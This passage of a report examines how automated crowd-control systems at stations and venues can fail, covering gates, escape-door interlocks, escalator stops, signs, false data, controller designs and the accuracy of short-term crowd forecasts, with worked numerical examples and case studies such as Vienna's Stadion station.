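If a gate loses its data but not its power, it still works, but the software can no longer track how full the concourse is. In the example, closing the gates would fill the forecourt to its limit in 6 minutes. Opening them fully, at 400 people a minute, would fill the concourse in about 3, because the 600 people already waiting would enter along with the new arrivals. Continuing to admit 120 a minute would allow 15 minutes before either space filled. The best response is therefore to keep the last rate and call a steward. The steward must come quickly, because if the trains also stop, admitting 120 people a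 minute will take the concourse from 800 to 1,600 in less than seven minutes.

When a fire alarm releases the exits, people from the concourse walk out into a forecourt that may already hold 1,800 people. Under the UK government's guidance, people should be able to leave the area around a building quickly. A waiting area should therefore not lie across the final exits, and the fire plan needs to include moving the people waiting there.

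### Interlocks on escape doors

An interlock is a separate mechanism that blocks or forces a device state regardless of software commands. Escape doors have the most developed interlock rules, and a crowd-management system has to follow them.

In the United States, the relevant device is the delayed egress lock. When a person pushes the door, an alarm sounds, and the door opens 15 seconds later, or 30 if the local authority has approved the longer delay. iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2026) reports that both main families of American model codes limit these locks in places of assembly. The NFPA codes, which include the Life Safety Code (NFPA 101), prohibit them on main entrances and exits. The International Building Code also restricts them, with an exception since 2018 for secondary exits from courtrooms. A stadium operator will therefore have few doors where such a lock is allowed.

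Where the codes allow them, the locks must release without delay when the sprinklers operate or the fire detection system responds. NFPA specifies that one heat detector, or at most two smoke detectors, must be enough to release them. The locks must also open if the power fails. The International codes require a switch that releases the locks remotely from the fire command centre or another approved place, but NFPA 101's section on these locks does not.

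After a release, somebody has to rearm the lock by hand. iDigHardware's *Delayed egress timer* (2015) explains that the rules require this to be done at the door, not from a control room. This is a good model for any door that crowd software can control. The command to release it can come from anywhere, but only a person at the door, who can see whether anyone is still coming, should be able to lock it.

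English guidance leads to much the same design. According to the UK government, electrically powered locks should unlock when the fire alarm operates, the power fails, the system has an error, or somebody uses the manual override. The override should be a call point on the side people escape from. In places of assembly, doors on escape routes from rooms with more than 60 people should have either no lock or a panic fastening, a bar that opens the door when people push against it. Crowd software should not be able to lock these doors.

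The link to the fire alarm also has to be dependable. Some release mechanisms react to the sound of the alarm instead of an electrical signal. *Door Release Mechanisms* (2025), guidance from the Northern Ireland Fire and Rescue Service (NIFRS), says that electronically secured doors on escape routes should not use sound-activated mechanisms.

The European standard for such systems is EN 13637, which CEN's *Building hardware* describes as covering the complete chain of release button, lock and control unit. CEN, the European standards body, confirmed it after a review that ended in September 2025. DHF's *Enhancing Building Safety*, a guide from the British door and hardware trade federation, sets out its grades:

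- Grade 0 has no delay.
- Grade 1 has a delay of 15 seconds.
- Grade 2 allows a delay of up to 180 seconds.
- A further mode, available only with Grade 2 and a central management system, lets security staff refuse exit altogether if the route beyond is dangerous.

At the Green Guide's rate, up to 164 people a minute can pass through a level exit two metres wide, so a 15-second delay holds back up to 41 people and a 180-second delay up to 492. The first people to reach the door could be under pressure from everyone behind them long before it opens.

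The refusal mode will probably appeal to designers of crowd systems because it lets a control room close a route that leads into a crush. It may be justified in rare cases, such as when there is smoke behind the door, but a person needs to make that decision. For ordinary congestion, a steward or a sign can send people elsewhere without locking anything. EN 13637 is voluntary, and DHF stresses that only a whole system can comply, even if its parts have been tested separately. An operator who connects crowd software to a compliant exit system should ask the manufacturer whether the system still complies.

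### Stopping and reversing an escalator

*Crowd management in train and metro stations* (Mensink, 2017) reports that escalators have a measured capacity of about 65 to 100 people a minute. Riders cannot step aside if the landing ahead is full, so a controller may have good reason to stop the escalator. But this will usually happen when the escalator is crowded, which is when stopping it can be most dangerous.

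Al-Sharif, in *The Two Modes of Failure of Escalator Braking Systems*, describes two ways a stop can go wrong. If the brake is too tight, a lightly loaded escalator stops abruptly and people fall. If the brake is too weak, a heavily loaded escalator does not stop. The stop command disconnects the motor, and the riders' weight pulls the steps downwards, even if the escalator had been going up. Reported speeds have reached 2 metres per second, four times a common operating speed for escalators. Pressing the button again has no effect, because the motor is already off. Engineers who later test the escalator empty may miss the fault, because friction alone will stop it.

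In one of Al-Sharif's cases, at Toronto's CN Tower in 1988, an adult worried about congestion at the bottom of an escalator pressed the emergency stop, much as a crowd controller would. Witnesses said the escalator seemed to speed up before it stopped, and nine children went to hospital after a pile-up.

A similar accident happened in India in May 2026. ThePrint's *Escalator halt at Thiruvananthapuram railway station leaves few passengers injured* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that somebody had pressed the emergency stop on a heavily crowded upward escalator, which halted with a jerk. In *India's Southern Railway Orders Probe After Sudden Escalator Reversal*, Fletcher (2026) reports that several trains had just arrived together and that the escalator moved slowly backwards after it stopped. The injuries were minor. An upward escalator at Beijing Zoo station also stopped and then ran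 backwards, but much faster, and TIME reported that a 13-year-old boy died.

The emergency stop should therefore remain a button for emergencies such as trapped clothing, and crowd software should have a separate, slower stop. Bellevue's municipal code (2013), from the American city's amended version of a transit safety standard, shows what this could look like. Before a remote stop of an escalator that counts as an escape route, there must be an audible warning of at least 15 seconds. Alternatively, an escalator with suitable controls can wait 5 seconds and then slow down by no more than 0.052 m/s². From a speed of 0.5 m/s, slowing down at this rate takes

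0.5 / 0.052 ≈ 9.6 seconds

and about 2.4 metres, so both methods take around 15 seconds. Al-Sharif gives 1 m/s² as the deceleration below which most falls should not happen, so the slow stop is nearly twenty times gentler than that limit. It is no substitute for the emergency brake, which under the European standard must stop a full downward escalator within one metre at the same speed.

If there is still room on the landing, it is better to stop people from boarding and let the escalator empty first. An escalator with a 12-metre slope and a speed of 0.5 m/s empties in 24 seconds. Reversal should always happen this way, and Mensink notes that it requires closing the escalator temporarily. The interlock in the escalator's own controls should block reversal until a member of staff at the landing has confirmed that the escalator is empty.

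Modern electric drives can produce the same deceleration whatever the load, which removes much of the risk. But braking still relies on a positive mechanical connection between the brake and the steps, as the *Granville Escalator Runaway Incident Summary Report*, on a 2023 accident, points out. The operator should ask for evidence of a full-load brake test before letting software stop an escalator during an event.

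A false alarm that stops an escalator can make people fall, even if the escalator is well maintained. Al-Sharif cites a finding that 2.5 per cent of unplanned stops can lead to falls. A stopped escalator can also be dangerous. If its brake has failed, it can start moving again under the weight of people using it as a staircase, so staff need to block both ends.

### Signs and announcements

Signs and loudspeakers cannot trap anybody, but they can move more people than a gate can. For *Understanding Crowd Behaviours*, Challenger, Clegg and Robinson (2009) reviewed more than 550 papers, books and reports for the UK's Cabinet Office and interviewed experienced police officers, academics and event managers. According to their guidance, a crowd's behaviour depends on both the information people receive and the information others withhold from them. In unfamiliar places, people walk more slowly,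 stop more often and rely heavily on signs and stewards. A wrong sign is therefore likely to mislead a concert audience more than commuters who use the same station every day.

Challenger and colleagues recommend messages that are specific, accurate, timely and from a credible source, and that people at the back as well as the front can both hear and see. "Platform 4 is full, use the east stairs for platform 6" meets this standard better than a request to avoid congestion. In an emergency, staff should describe the threat and explain how to get out. Fear of causing panic is a bad reason to delay a warning, because panic is rare, and telling people not to panic may make them more anxious. Challenger and colleagues present this advice as their interpretation of the evidence. That evidence was not about screens that software changes every minute, so it supports automated signs only indirectly.

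Information can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Mensink describes a study at Leiden station in the Netherlands, where researchers put markings on the stairs to guide people in each direction. The markings reduced the stairs' total capacity when most people were going down. At Tobalaba metro station in Santiago, staff close a gate on the platform during the morning peak to keep two streams of passengers apart. Travel times on one line fell by 6.5 per cent, but passengers had to know before boarding which end of the train to use, and those who got it wrong walked further.

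A sign that directs people away from a gate should change before the gate closes. If 200 people a minute pass a sign that is two minutes' walk from the gate, 400 people are between the two when the sign changes. If the gate closes at the same moment, they will arrive at a closed gate, and some will turn round and walk against the people behind them. The sign should be at a point where people can still choose another route, and the gate should stay open until those 400 have gone through.

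A frozen sign can be worse than a dark one, because people will keep following it. Each message should therefore have an expiry time, after which the sign returns to its standard directions. A blank departure board is also a problem, because passengers tend to stand in front of it until a platform appears. The permanent emergency exit signs should stay outside the software's control, and the fire alarm's voice messages should override anything the crowd system is playing.

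### False data and cyberattacks

A controller can also do harm when every device works, if its data are wrong. If the camera system's count in the example freezes at 800 people while the concourse is filling, the controller keeps the gates open. If the count freezes at 1,600, the controller keeps them closed while the forecourt fills. Either error can be dangerous, so designers cannot solve the problem by making the software assume the worst about one space.

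A second, independent count helps reveal errors. If the gate counters show 80 more people entering than leaving each minute, the camera total should rise by 400 in five minutes. If it has not changed, one of the counts is wrong, and the system should report the mismatch and stop changing the gates. A steward's report by radio is a useful third source because it does not depend on the same network.

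Attackers have already hacked some of the types of device in the table. In July 2021, a cyberattack made departure boards at railway stations in Iran show false delays and cancellations, along with a telephone number for the supreme leader's office. Iranian media reported chaos at stations. The false information on the boards was enough to affect where people stood and waited.

In November 2016, ransomware infected computers at San Francisco's transit agency. As a precaution, the agency turned off the ticket machines and fare gates in its underground stations and let passengers travel free. That was a sensible safe state on an ordinary weekend. But if the gates had been the only limit on entry to a full platform after a match, turning them off would have removed that limit. A plan for cyberattacks therefore needs enough staff to limit entry by hand.

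Because locks must open on a system error, an attacker can easily open them by causing one. This risk is acceptable for escape doors, because an attacker could otherwise keep them shut. At entrances, it is another reason to have staff nearby.

The most important limits should be built into the device's own controller, where neither a faulty forecast nor an intruder in the main system can change them. An entrance gate, for instance, could have a timer that ends any full closure after three minutes and returns the gate to a metered rate unless a person at the gate renews the closure. In the example, the forecourt would hold 1,200 people, or 2 per m², when the timer ran out. The fire alarm should be wired directly to the locks so that the connection works with the network switched off, and staff should be able to open every gate with a key or a handle.

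## How automatic controllers decide when to open, close or slow a gate

A timer built into a gate can end a closure that has lasted too long, but the controller has to decide when to start one. Controllers range from one-line rules to neural networks that nobody can read as rules. All of them work towards a measurable goal, which in most published research is smooth walking rather than avoiding a crush.

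### Threshold rules

A threshold rule closes a gate when the measured density passes a set value. If the gate also reopens at that value, it opens and closes repeatedly. Suppose the threshold in the example concourse is 3 people per m², or 1,200 people, and the software checks the count every ten seconds. With a queue outside, open gates admit 400 people a minute, while 120 leave. The count rises by about 47 in ten seconds when the gates are open and falls by 20 when they are closed. While the queue lasts, the gates therefore open for ten seconds, close for 20 or 30, and open again, which encourages people to rush towards gates that are about to close.

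To keep a gate from opening and closing too often, controllers usually reopen it at a lower count than the one that closes it, a gap engineers call hysteresis. For example, suppose the gates close at 1,200 people and reopen at 1,000, with about 400 people a minute entering when the gates are open and 120 a minute leaving throughout. Each closure then lasts 1 minute 40 seconds, and each opening lasts about 43 seconds and lets in almost 290 people. A wider gap means fewer gate movements but longer closures and bigger rushes when the gates reopen. Closures also last longer when people leave more slowly. If the outflow halves to 60 a minute, the count takes 3 minutes 20 seconds to fall to 1,000, so a three-minute limit on closures would reopen the gates before it got there.

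One of the two controllers in *PedNStream* narrows a gate by a fixed step when the density exceeds a threshold and otherwise widens it by the same step. *PedNStream* describes this rule as prone to oscillation near the threshold. The step is also equally small whether the density is 3.1 or 6 people per m².

A crowd manager can inspect a threshold rule completely, because the screen can show both of its threshold values beside the live reading. The effect of wrong data is also easy to work out. If the cameras miss one person in five, gates set to close at 1,200 people will actually close at 1,500. If the count freezes, the gates stay open or closed regardless of the crowd.

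### The stadium station in Vienna

The best-documented real system of this kind is at Stadion station in Vienna, which opened shortly before the Euro 2008 football championship, about 200 metres from the stadium. Researchers at the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) designed the system's rules in simulation. *Macroscopic Pedestrian Flow Simulation for Designing Crowd Control Measures in Public Transport* (Bauer, Seer and Braendle, 2007) describes a model for finding rules to restrict access, for example to keep the density in particular areas below a limit. The model includes arriving trains and errors in the density measurements. *Design of Decision Rules for Crowd Controlling Using Macroscopic Pedestrian Flow Simulation* (Seer, Brändle and Bauer, 2010) then simulated the station with the resulting rules in place. *Estimating Pedestrian Movement Characteristics for Crowd Control at Public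 Transport Facilities* combined controlled experiments with data from real crowds to find out how many people the station's bottlenecks could carry.

The goal was therefore a limit on density, which is much closer to crush risk than walking speed is.

Accounts differ on how much of the crowd management system at Vienna's Stadium metro station was automatic. AIT's product page, *Computer-aided crowd management system to automatically optimize flows in public transit infrastructures*, calls the system CONTROL and claims that it "automatically controls" access restrictions and contributed to the success of Euro 2008. *Wiener Linien's metro station 'Stadium' Meeting challenges of big events* (Kritzer, 2012), written by the then deputy head of metro operations in Vienna, calls the system RAVE and describes less automation. Infrared cameras count people on the stairs, and the software calculates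 how many are inside the station. The software then proposes one of three settings, including closed, for each of eight gates, and staff operate the gates.

CONTROL and RAVE appear to be two names for the same technology. AIT may also offer a version that moves gates by itself, but Kritzer, who calls the staff "irreplaceable", says the system in Vienna automated the counting and the proposals but not the gates. The Vienna system was therefore advice-only.

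The evidence that the system worked comes from the people who built it. The Agility Effect, a website linked to the company that installed the system, reported in 2018 that 22,000 spectators got home in under an hour after each Euro 2008 match. Kritzer puts the trains' one-way capacity at 24,000 people an hour, so they must have left nearly full. This is a good result for transport, but it does not measure crowding, and there was no comparable match without the software. Much of the result is probably also due to the building, which has barriers outside to break up crowd pressure, four separate corridors to the platforms, and an emergency exit in each.

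The train service may be the system's most vulnerable input. The gates admit roughly as many people as the next train can carry, about 880, based on a predefined interval between trains. If a train fails to arrive and the gates keep admitting people at the same rate, another 880 will be on the stairs and platforms within a few minutes. Kritzer cites irregular trains as one reason to keep staff there. Counting errors can also build up. If the sensors missed 2 per cent of 22,000 people and nobody corrected the total, the count would be 440 too low, or half a trainload.

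In 2018, The Agility Effect described nine years of smooth operation. In July 2026, *Diese Frau moderiert den Massenansturm auf Öffis* (Stewart, 2026) profiled an employee who uses humour and tact to keep order among the crowds travelling to and from the stadium. So people still manage these crowds, but it is unclear whether the software still advises them.

### Feedback metering

Feedback metering adjusts the rate of entry in small steps instead of switching between open and closed. Engineers developed it for motorways, where traffic lights on slip roads limit how many cars can join. At each step,

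new rate = old rate + gain × (target density − measured density).

The gain sets how strongly the rate responds to an error. Suppose the target is 3 people per m², the cameras measure 3.5, the gates are admitting 160 people a minute and the gain is 40. The new rate is

160 + 40 × (3 − 3.5) = 140 people a minute.

With a gain of 400, the same reading gives 160 − 200 = −40, so the gates close completely. The table continues the calculation in one-minute steps, assuming a queue outside and 120 people leaving each minute. Each cell shows the density, then the new entry rate.

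| Minute | Gain 40 | Gain 400 | Gain 40 with damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5; 140 | 3.5; 0 | 3.5; 120 |
| 3 | 3.5; 77 | 2.7; 160 | 3.4; 91 |
| 6 | 3.1; 50 | 3.3; 80 | 3.2; 101 |
| 9 | 2.6; 82 | 2.7; 160 | 3.1; 112 |
| 12 | 2.5; 146 | 3.3; 80 | 3.0; 117 |

With the high gain, the rate swings between 0 and 240 people a minute every six minutes. The low gain also produces swings, which take about 20 minutes each and never die out while the outflow stays constant. The controller keeps reducing the rate for as long as the density is above the target, so by the time the density is back near 3, the gates are admitting only 50 people a minute and the concourse keeps emptying. On a motorway, more cars leave a stretch of road as it fills up, at least until it jams, and this damps the swings. The outflow from a concourse can't rise in this way when its exits are already at capacity, so the swings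 aren't damped.

The last column adds a damping term, which lowers the rate further while the density is rising and raises it while the density is falling. In this example, the term is 200 times the change in density over the last minute. The density had just risen from 3.4 to 3.5, so the first step is 160 − 20 − 20 = 120. After that, the density approaches the target without overshooting. Anyone buying a metering controller should ask for this kind of calculation for their own exits, because settings that work in one building can make the density oscillate in another.

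A crowd manager can check each step with a calculator. Swings in density and entry rate are harder to spot from the current numbers, so the screen should also plot both over the last half hour.

Wrong data is more dangerous here than with a threshold, because each step starts from the previous rate, so a constant error accumulates. If the reading freezes at 3.5, the basic rule with a gain of 40 cuts the rate by 20 people a minute at every step, and a gate that starts at 120 closes within six minutes. If it freezes at 2.5, the rate climbs from 120 to the maximum of 400 in 14 minutes, however full the concourse is. The controller therefore needs fixed upper and lower limits on the rate, as well as the second count that reveals a frozen reading.

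### Simulations that measured smooth flow

Molyneaux, Scarinci and Bierlaire (2019), in *Design and analysis of control strategies for pedestrian flows*, simulated gates at a four-way junction of the kind found under many railway stations. Two gates held back passengers coming from the trains, while people in the main corridor walked through freely. Every second, the software counted the people in the junction whose surroundings had a density above 3.49 people per m². If that number is κ, each gate admitted

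5.31 − 1.94κ − 2.04κ² people per second.

The flow through the gate is about 319 people a minute when nobody is in a crowded spot. It falls to about 80 when one person is, and the gate closes when two people are. A single false detection would therefore cut the flow by three-quarters until the next reading.

An optimisation program had chosen these numbers, including the threshold of 3.49, to shorten the longer journeys. Across 500 simulated runs, the typical travel time barely changed. Passengers who came through the gates took 23.6 seconds instead of 23.0, and people in the corridor took 24.8 instead of 27.3. Density in the junction fell significantly. Molyneaux and colleagues concluded that gates helped less than similar controls do on roads, and turned to a different device.

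For somebody trying to prevent a crush, the lower density would have been the main result. But it is incomplete evidence of safety, because density was measured only inside the junction and not among the people waiting behind the gates.

They preferred a movable divider along a corridor, which gives each walking direction a share of the width in proportion to its flow. With 150 people a minute going one way and 50 the other, an 8-metre underpass splits into 6 metres and 2. The divider moves only when the balance changes by more than 10 per cent, which stops it from constantly shifting back and forth, as a gap between two thresholds would.

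In a simulation of three movable dividers in an underpass at Lausanne station, based on ten days of passenger-tracking data, median travel times fell by one or two seconds. They fell by about 5 per cent in total if passengers could also switch to the nearest ramp for their platform. In a simpler test with one straight corridor, the median fell from 37.9 seconds to 29.6. A fixed divider, which needs no software, cut the median to 31.5 seconds, about three-quarters of that gain.

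In the underpass, passengers making short trips across the corridor took longer. In the straight corridor, the smaller stream was slower with the moving divider than with the fixed one because it had less room and became more congested. Average travel time does not show this, but a crowd manager needs to know when a small group is squeezed into a narrow lane. The dividers respond only to the number of people entering. If the counter for the larger stream failed and read zero, its lane would shrink to the minimum width while 150 people a minute kept arriving, and the controller would have no measurement of the resulting jam.

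The other controller in *PedNStream* compares the density on the two sides of a gate. The change in the gate's width is

gain × (density before the gate − density after it),

up to a maximum step. Both of the paper's controllers operated seven gates in a simulation of central Delft during a festival-like event with two peaks. On one route through the controlled area, both improved the average flow and walking speed, over five simulated runs with different random numbers. The threshold rule gave the highest flow, and the comparison rule gave the highest speed.

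Neither quantity measures crush risk, and the comparison rule ignores the danger that both sides are too crowded. If the density is 5 people per m² on both sides, the difference is zero and the gate stays where it is. If the density is 6 before the gate and 5 after it, the gate opens further and lets more people into a space that is already too full. A sensor beyond the gate that fails and reads zero has the same effect. A crowd manager can see these problems from the formula, which is a strong argument for using an explicit formula. The remedy is a separate density limit for each side that overrides the comparison.

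### Rolling-horizon optimisation

Unlike the controllers described so far, which respond to what sensors have just measured, rolling-horizon optimisation chooses gate settings by predicting their effects. The software estimates the current state of the building, simulates the next few minutes with several gate settings, and scores each result using an objective, a formula that defines what counts as good. It applies the best setting for a short time, perhaps a minute, then measures again and repeats the process.

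With the starting numbers and flows of the earlier forecourt example, four possible entry rates lead to these results after ten minutes:

| People admitted per minute | Concourse (people per m²) | Forecourt (people per m²) | People who have left by train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 800 |
| 120 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1,200 |
| 160 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1,200 |

At every setting except closed, 1,200 people leave by train and the same total number are still waiting. An objective based on departures or total waiting time would therefore give 120, 160 and 200 the same score, although 200 fills the concourse to its limit. If the objective were to minimise the highest density in either space, 120 would score best. Both objectives use the same simulation, so whether the recommendation is safe depends only on the choice of objective.

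Molyneaux and colleagues set out a general design for rolling-horizon control of crowds. Sensors rarely cover a whole building, so the software has to estimate what they miss. People also behave somewhat randomly, so it should run each forecast several times and look at the spread of results. And it has to allow for people's reactions to the gate, since a long queue will make some of them go another way, which changes the forecast that justified the setting. But Molyneaux and colleagues used no forecasts in their own simulations and left the value of prediction to later research. *PedNStream* also lists optimisation as future work, though it cites an earlier proposal for controlling a metro station's gates and escalators in this way. The case for rolling-horizon control of crowds therefore rests more on reasoning than on trials.

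A crowd manager cannot check every step of the simulation but can check a table like the one above if the software also shows its assumptions. For example, a manager who has just heard on the radio that a train is cancelled can see that "120 people leave per minute" is wrong. The next count corrects the forecast if the concourse is fuller than expected, but it doesn't correct a false assumption about the next train. A count that is too low also makes every option look safer than it is.

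### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error instead of following a written rule. It tries many actions in a simulation, receives a score called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to high rewards. Researchers have applied this method to limiting entry across several metro stations, aiming to get every passenger onto their train.

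Alolyan, Wang and Alonayzan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Crowd Flow Control Using Dynamic Barriers*, trained a controller for barriers at large events such as pilgrimages. They marked the walkable areas and barriers in an image of a crowd, detected people's heads with software, and built a simulation from the result. The controller receives the position and speed of every simulated person and can shift or rotate each pair of barriers. Its reward is the negative of

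*a* × share of people who have stopped + *b* × (1 − average speed / maximum speed),

where the weights *a* and *b* add up to 1. The controller loses points when people stop or walk slowly, and density does not appear in the formula. These were the average results over a range of crowd sizes:

| Barriers | People who had stopped | People passing per second |
|---|---|---|
| Existing layout | 10.4% | 4.6 |
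| Learned layout | 7.2% | 5.1 |
| All open | 3.5% | 5.4 |
| All closed | 64.2% | 2.0 |

The learned layout beat the existing one, but opening every barrier beat both and also gave the highest walking speed. Alolyan and colleagues point out that this would defeat the purpose of the barriers, which is to regulate the crowd. But the reward doesn't represent that purpose, so with more training the controller might have learned to open every barrier.

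The reward can also fail to reflect a crush. If 30 people in a crowd of 1,500 cannot move, the share of stopped people rises by only two percentage points, and faster walking elsewhere can offset that. Because the pilgrims at Mina never stopped completely, the software might not have counted them, depending on its definition of "stopped". People waiting safely in a spacious holding area, however, would lower the reward.

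The controller trained on crowds of 100 to 700 people. Alolyan and colleagues also tested it with 10 and 1,500, and their results suggest that what it learned carries over to other crowd sizes, though they tested only one simulated scene. They call for more scenes and live observations before anyone considers real use. They also want to use known corridor widths or site maps to convert distances in the image into real distances. Without that conversion, adding density to the reward would not help much, because the software could not reliably calculate people per square metre.

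A crowd manager can inspect the reward, the range of crowds used in training, the test results, and each barrier movement before it happens, but cannot read the trained network as a set of rules. The network will produce a movement for any input, including a crowd unlike any in its training or a camera image with half the people missing, and its output does not show when that movement may be unreliable. A separate, simpler program should compare the live data with the training range. When the data fall outside that range, the program should leave the barriers where they are and call staff.

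### Putting danger into the objective

A controller is safer if it treats density limits as conditions that every option must meet, in each space where people walk or wait, and uses travel time only to choose among the options that meet them. Adding density to the objective as one more weighted term is not enough, because a large gain in convenience can outweigh a local danger. For example, saving ten seconds each for 5,000 people adds up to almost 14 hours, which with the wrong weights could outweigh a corner at 7 people per m². If no option meets the limits, the software should alert the crowd manager instead of presenting the least bad option as a normal recommendation.

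An operator can easily test an objective before connecting it to anything by scoring a few obviously bad settings, such as all gates open with a full concourse or all gates closed with a full forecourt. If one of them gets the best possible score, the objective is missing something, and a better controller would only find the bad setting faster.

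## How far a forecast of the next few minutes can be trusted

A controller with a well-chosen objective can still pick the wrong gate setting if its forecast is wrong. Published forecasts of ordinary crowds stay accurate for about ten minutes, sometimes longer. None of the studies below measured how well a forecast works in a real crowd dense enough to be dangerous.

### Starting a simulation from live counts

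Cameras often count only the people who cross a line, but a simulation needs a starting position for every person. In *Development of a Real-Time Crowd Flow Prediction and Visualization Platform*, Yasufuku and Takahashi (2024) solved this for the area around the Tokyo Dome, a stadium for 55,000 people, by starting the simulation ten minutes in the past. The software released simulated people at the counting lines at the recorded rates and let them walk towards the station. The first took two or three minutes to reach the footbridge that the researchers wanted to forecast. By the time the simulation caught up with the present, simulated people filled the whole route in about the right numbers.

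From that moment, the simulation has to include people whom no camera has counted yet. A live system therefore has to forecast the inflow and then simulate what those people do, so errors in the forecast carry over into the simulation.

The German research project Hermes built an evacuation assistant for the football and concert arena in Düsseldorf. Cameras supplied the number of people in each section, and the arena's safety system supplied the state of the doors and showed which areas were full of smoke. According to Kemloh Wagoum's *Route Choice Modelling and Runtime Optimisation for Simulation of Building Evacuation*, the team worked with a copy of the safety system so that a test could not interfere with the real one.

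### Correcting the simulation as new counts arrive

Even a simulation that starts correctly drifts away from the real crowd. *Next Generation Equation-Free Multiscale Modelling of Crowd Dynamics via Machine Learning* (2025) reports that predictions were very accurate one step ahead, but that errors accumulated when each step started from the previous prediction. The long runs also slightly underestimated the highest densities, which is more dangerous than overestimating them.

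*Agent-Based Modelling for Urban Analytics* (2022) points out that adjusting a setting such as walking speed does not help once a running simulation has diverged from the real crowd, because the simulated people are already in the wrong places. Weather forecasters deal with this problem through data assimilation, a family of methods that use new measurements to correct the state of a running model. *Simulating Crowds in Real Time with Agent-Based Modelling and a Particle Filter* (2019) applies one of these methods, the particle filter, to crowds. The software runs many slightly different copies of the simulation. When a new measurement arrives, it keeps and multiplies the copies that come closest to it and drops the others.

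Forecasting gets harder as the crowd grows, and earlier attempts to locate every individual had handled no more than about 40 people. Makinoshima and Oishi (2022), in *Crowd flow forecasting via agent-based simulations with sequential latent parameter estimation*, used a filter that handled 5,000. It estimated only what share of the crowd preferred each side and what share had set off, rather than locating individuals. In the test, a simulated beach evacuation, 90 per cent of the people had left after 374 seconds. The filter received the starting positions and regular maps of the number of people in each square metre. Its forecast of that time was off by 39.3 per cent after 50 seconds of observation, 21.4 per cent after 100, 0.3 per cent after 150 and 1.6 per cent after 200.

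So the forecast became good when 40 per cent of that time had passed. The "real" crowd was also a simulation, built with the same basic walking model as the forecast, and an actual crowd would probably be harder to follow.

### Where the errors come from

Makinoshima and Oishi repeated the test with a single camera. A camera that covered 16 per cent of the area but faced the main stream of people gave nearly the same forecast as a complete view, while one that covered 24 per cent but missed it gave a worse forecast. Operators should therefore choose camera positions based on where people will walk, and test the forecast with individual cameras switched off.

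Yasufuku and Takahashi varied the inflow in their simulation to test the effect of counting errors. With errors of up to 20 per cent either way, the number of people on the footbridge stayed within a similar margin. With 50 per cent too many people, the number rose sharply after the tenth minute because a queue had formed. Counting errors therefore matter most when a place is close to capacity.

In *Forecasting Crowd Movements in Real-Time*, Godoy (2020) simulated 48 scenarios in advance for SAIL, a nautical festival in Amsterdam. The software then searched for the scenario that best matched the current counts, which avoided heavy live computing. In simulated tests at high density, undercounting did more harm than overcounting because it led the software to pick a quieter scenario. This was partly because the set had no busier scenario to pick when the crowd was overcounted, so systems with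 other designs may be less tolerant of overcounting.

A forecast can be wrong if its model leaves out how people choose where to go. Makinoshima and Oishi simulated the evacuation of 5,000 people from a beach, 4,500 of whom followed those around them. They ran the simulation 500 times with the same starting positions and departure times, varying only which side the other 500 people chose. Ninety per cent of people had left after 338 seconds in the fastest run and 448 seconds in the slowest. For the slowest run, the forecast was off by a third even after 200 seconds of observation, because the forecasting model did not account for people following one another. The forecast improved when the researchers added a setting for the choice between two neighbouring exits, but they first had to work out that this choice mattered.

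Kemloh Wagoum found a similar gap between simulated and real crowds in Düsseldorf. In one section of the arena, spectators hardly used the two outermost front exits, apparently because the doors looked closed. The simulated spectators used all the front exits about equally. If one real spectator opens such a door, others start to use it, so one person can make the forecast wrong. But football crowds followed much the same pattern at nine matches, so an operator can take likely destinations from earlier matches. The pattern varied more at four concerts.

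A forecasting program that has learned from past counts has little information to work from when something new happens. In *Evaluating Crowd Flow Forecasting Algorithms for Indoor Pedestrian Spaces*, Mai, Duives and colleagues (2025) tested a range of such programs, from traditional machine learning to deep learning, on simulated data. All of them performed poorly in situations missing from their training, such as evacuations. Godoy describes a related problem, in which two crowds look alike now but develop differently because the crowding has different causes.

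### Measured accuracy

The Tokyo Dome study covered the end of one baseball game. It scored the simulated flow over the footbridge against the camera counts with the Nash–Sutcliffe coefficient, which is

1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the counts and their average).

The simulation's forecast of how many people would cross scored 0.797 for the first ten minutes and −1.11 for the next ten. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that always gives the average count scores 0, and researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good. In the second ten minutes, the simulation's squared errors were more than twice those of always forecasting the average. At minute 13, it forecast 43.2 per cent too few people crossing.

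The simulation came closer to reality when the researchers raised the inflow by 20 to 50 per cent, so the cameras may have undercounted as the crowd grew. Stop-and-go waves from a pedestrian crossing with traffic lights also reached the bridge, and the simulation did not reproduce their timing correctly.

Even the good score for the first ten minutes overstates how well the system would perform live. Yasufuku and Takahashi gave it the arrivals that cameras later recorded, which a live system would have to forecast. They also used data from the same 20 minutes to set how people split between some of the routes. The test therefore shows that the walking model works when somebody already knows how many people are coming and roughly where they are going.

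Computing time was less of a problem. The largest run covered 30 minutes and 3,254 people and took 1 minute 35 seconds on one computer with a 24-core processor. The time grew almost in proportion to the number of people, so a run with 20,000 people would take nearly ten minutes on the same machine, about as long as the forecast remained useful.

The Hermes project aimed to simulate 15 minutes of movement by 50,000 people in 2 minutes. According to the University of Wuppertal's *Hermes* page, the plan was to update the forecast every minute. On a small computer cluster, the team took 130 seconds to simulate a 508-second exit by 20,000 people. Kemloh Wagoum expected more processors to close the gap with the target speed. The team tested the assistant in the arena in summer 2011, usually with smaller crowds, but had no data from a real evacuation to compare it with. Hermes showed that a large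 simulation can run fast enough, but its accuracy in an emergency remained unknown.

Researchers in Delft ran a much larger field test at the SAIL festival of August 2025, which drew roughly 2.5 million people. In *Short-term crowd forecasting for SAIL2025*, Daamen, Hari and colleagues (2026) describe a program that learned only from live sensor, weather and event data and forecast up to four hours ahead. A filter corrected the forecasts as counts came in. The organisers also experimented with live simulations based on sensor data, according to Safe Software's *Building a digital twin for proactive crowd management during SAIL*.

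*Towards Reliable Zero-Shot Crowd Forecasting* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose forecasting programs, from Google and Amazon, on counts from 11 sensors at the festival, without training them on local data. Every 90 seconds, the programs forecast the next hour of counts, giving ranges meant to contain the true count 80 per cent of the time. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for mass gatherings, used a program trained on 12 earlier events to forecast density in each zone.

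| Source and setting | Minutes ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Drishti AI-Event Guardian*, data from an event kept out of training | 5 | Density wrong by 8.3% on average |
| Yasufuku and Takahashi, footbridge after a baseball game | 0–10 | Score 0.797 |
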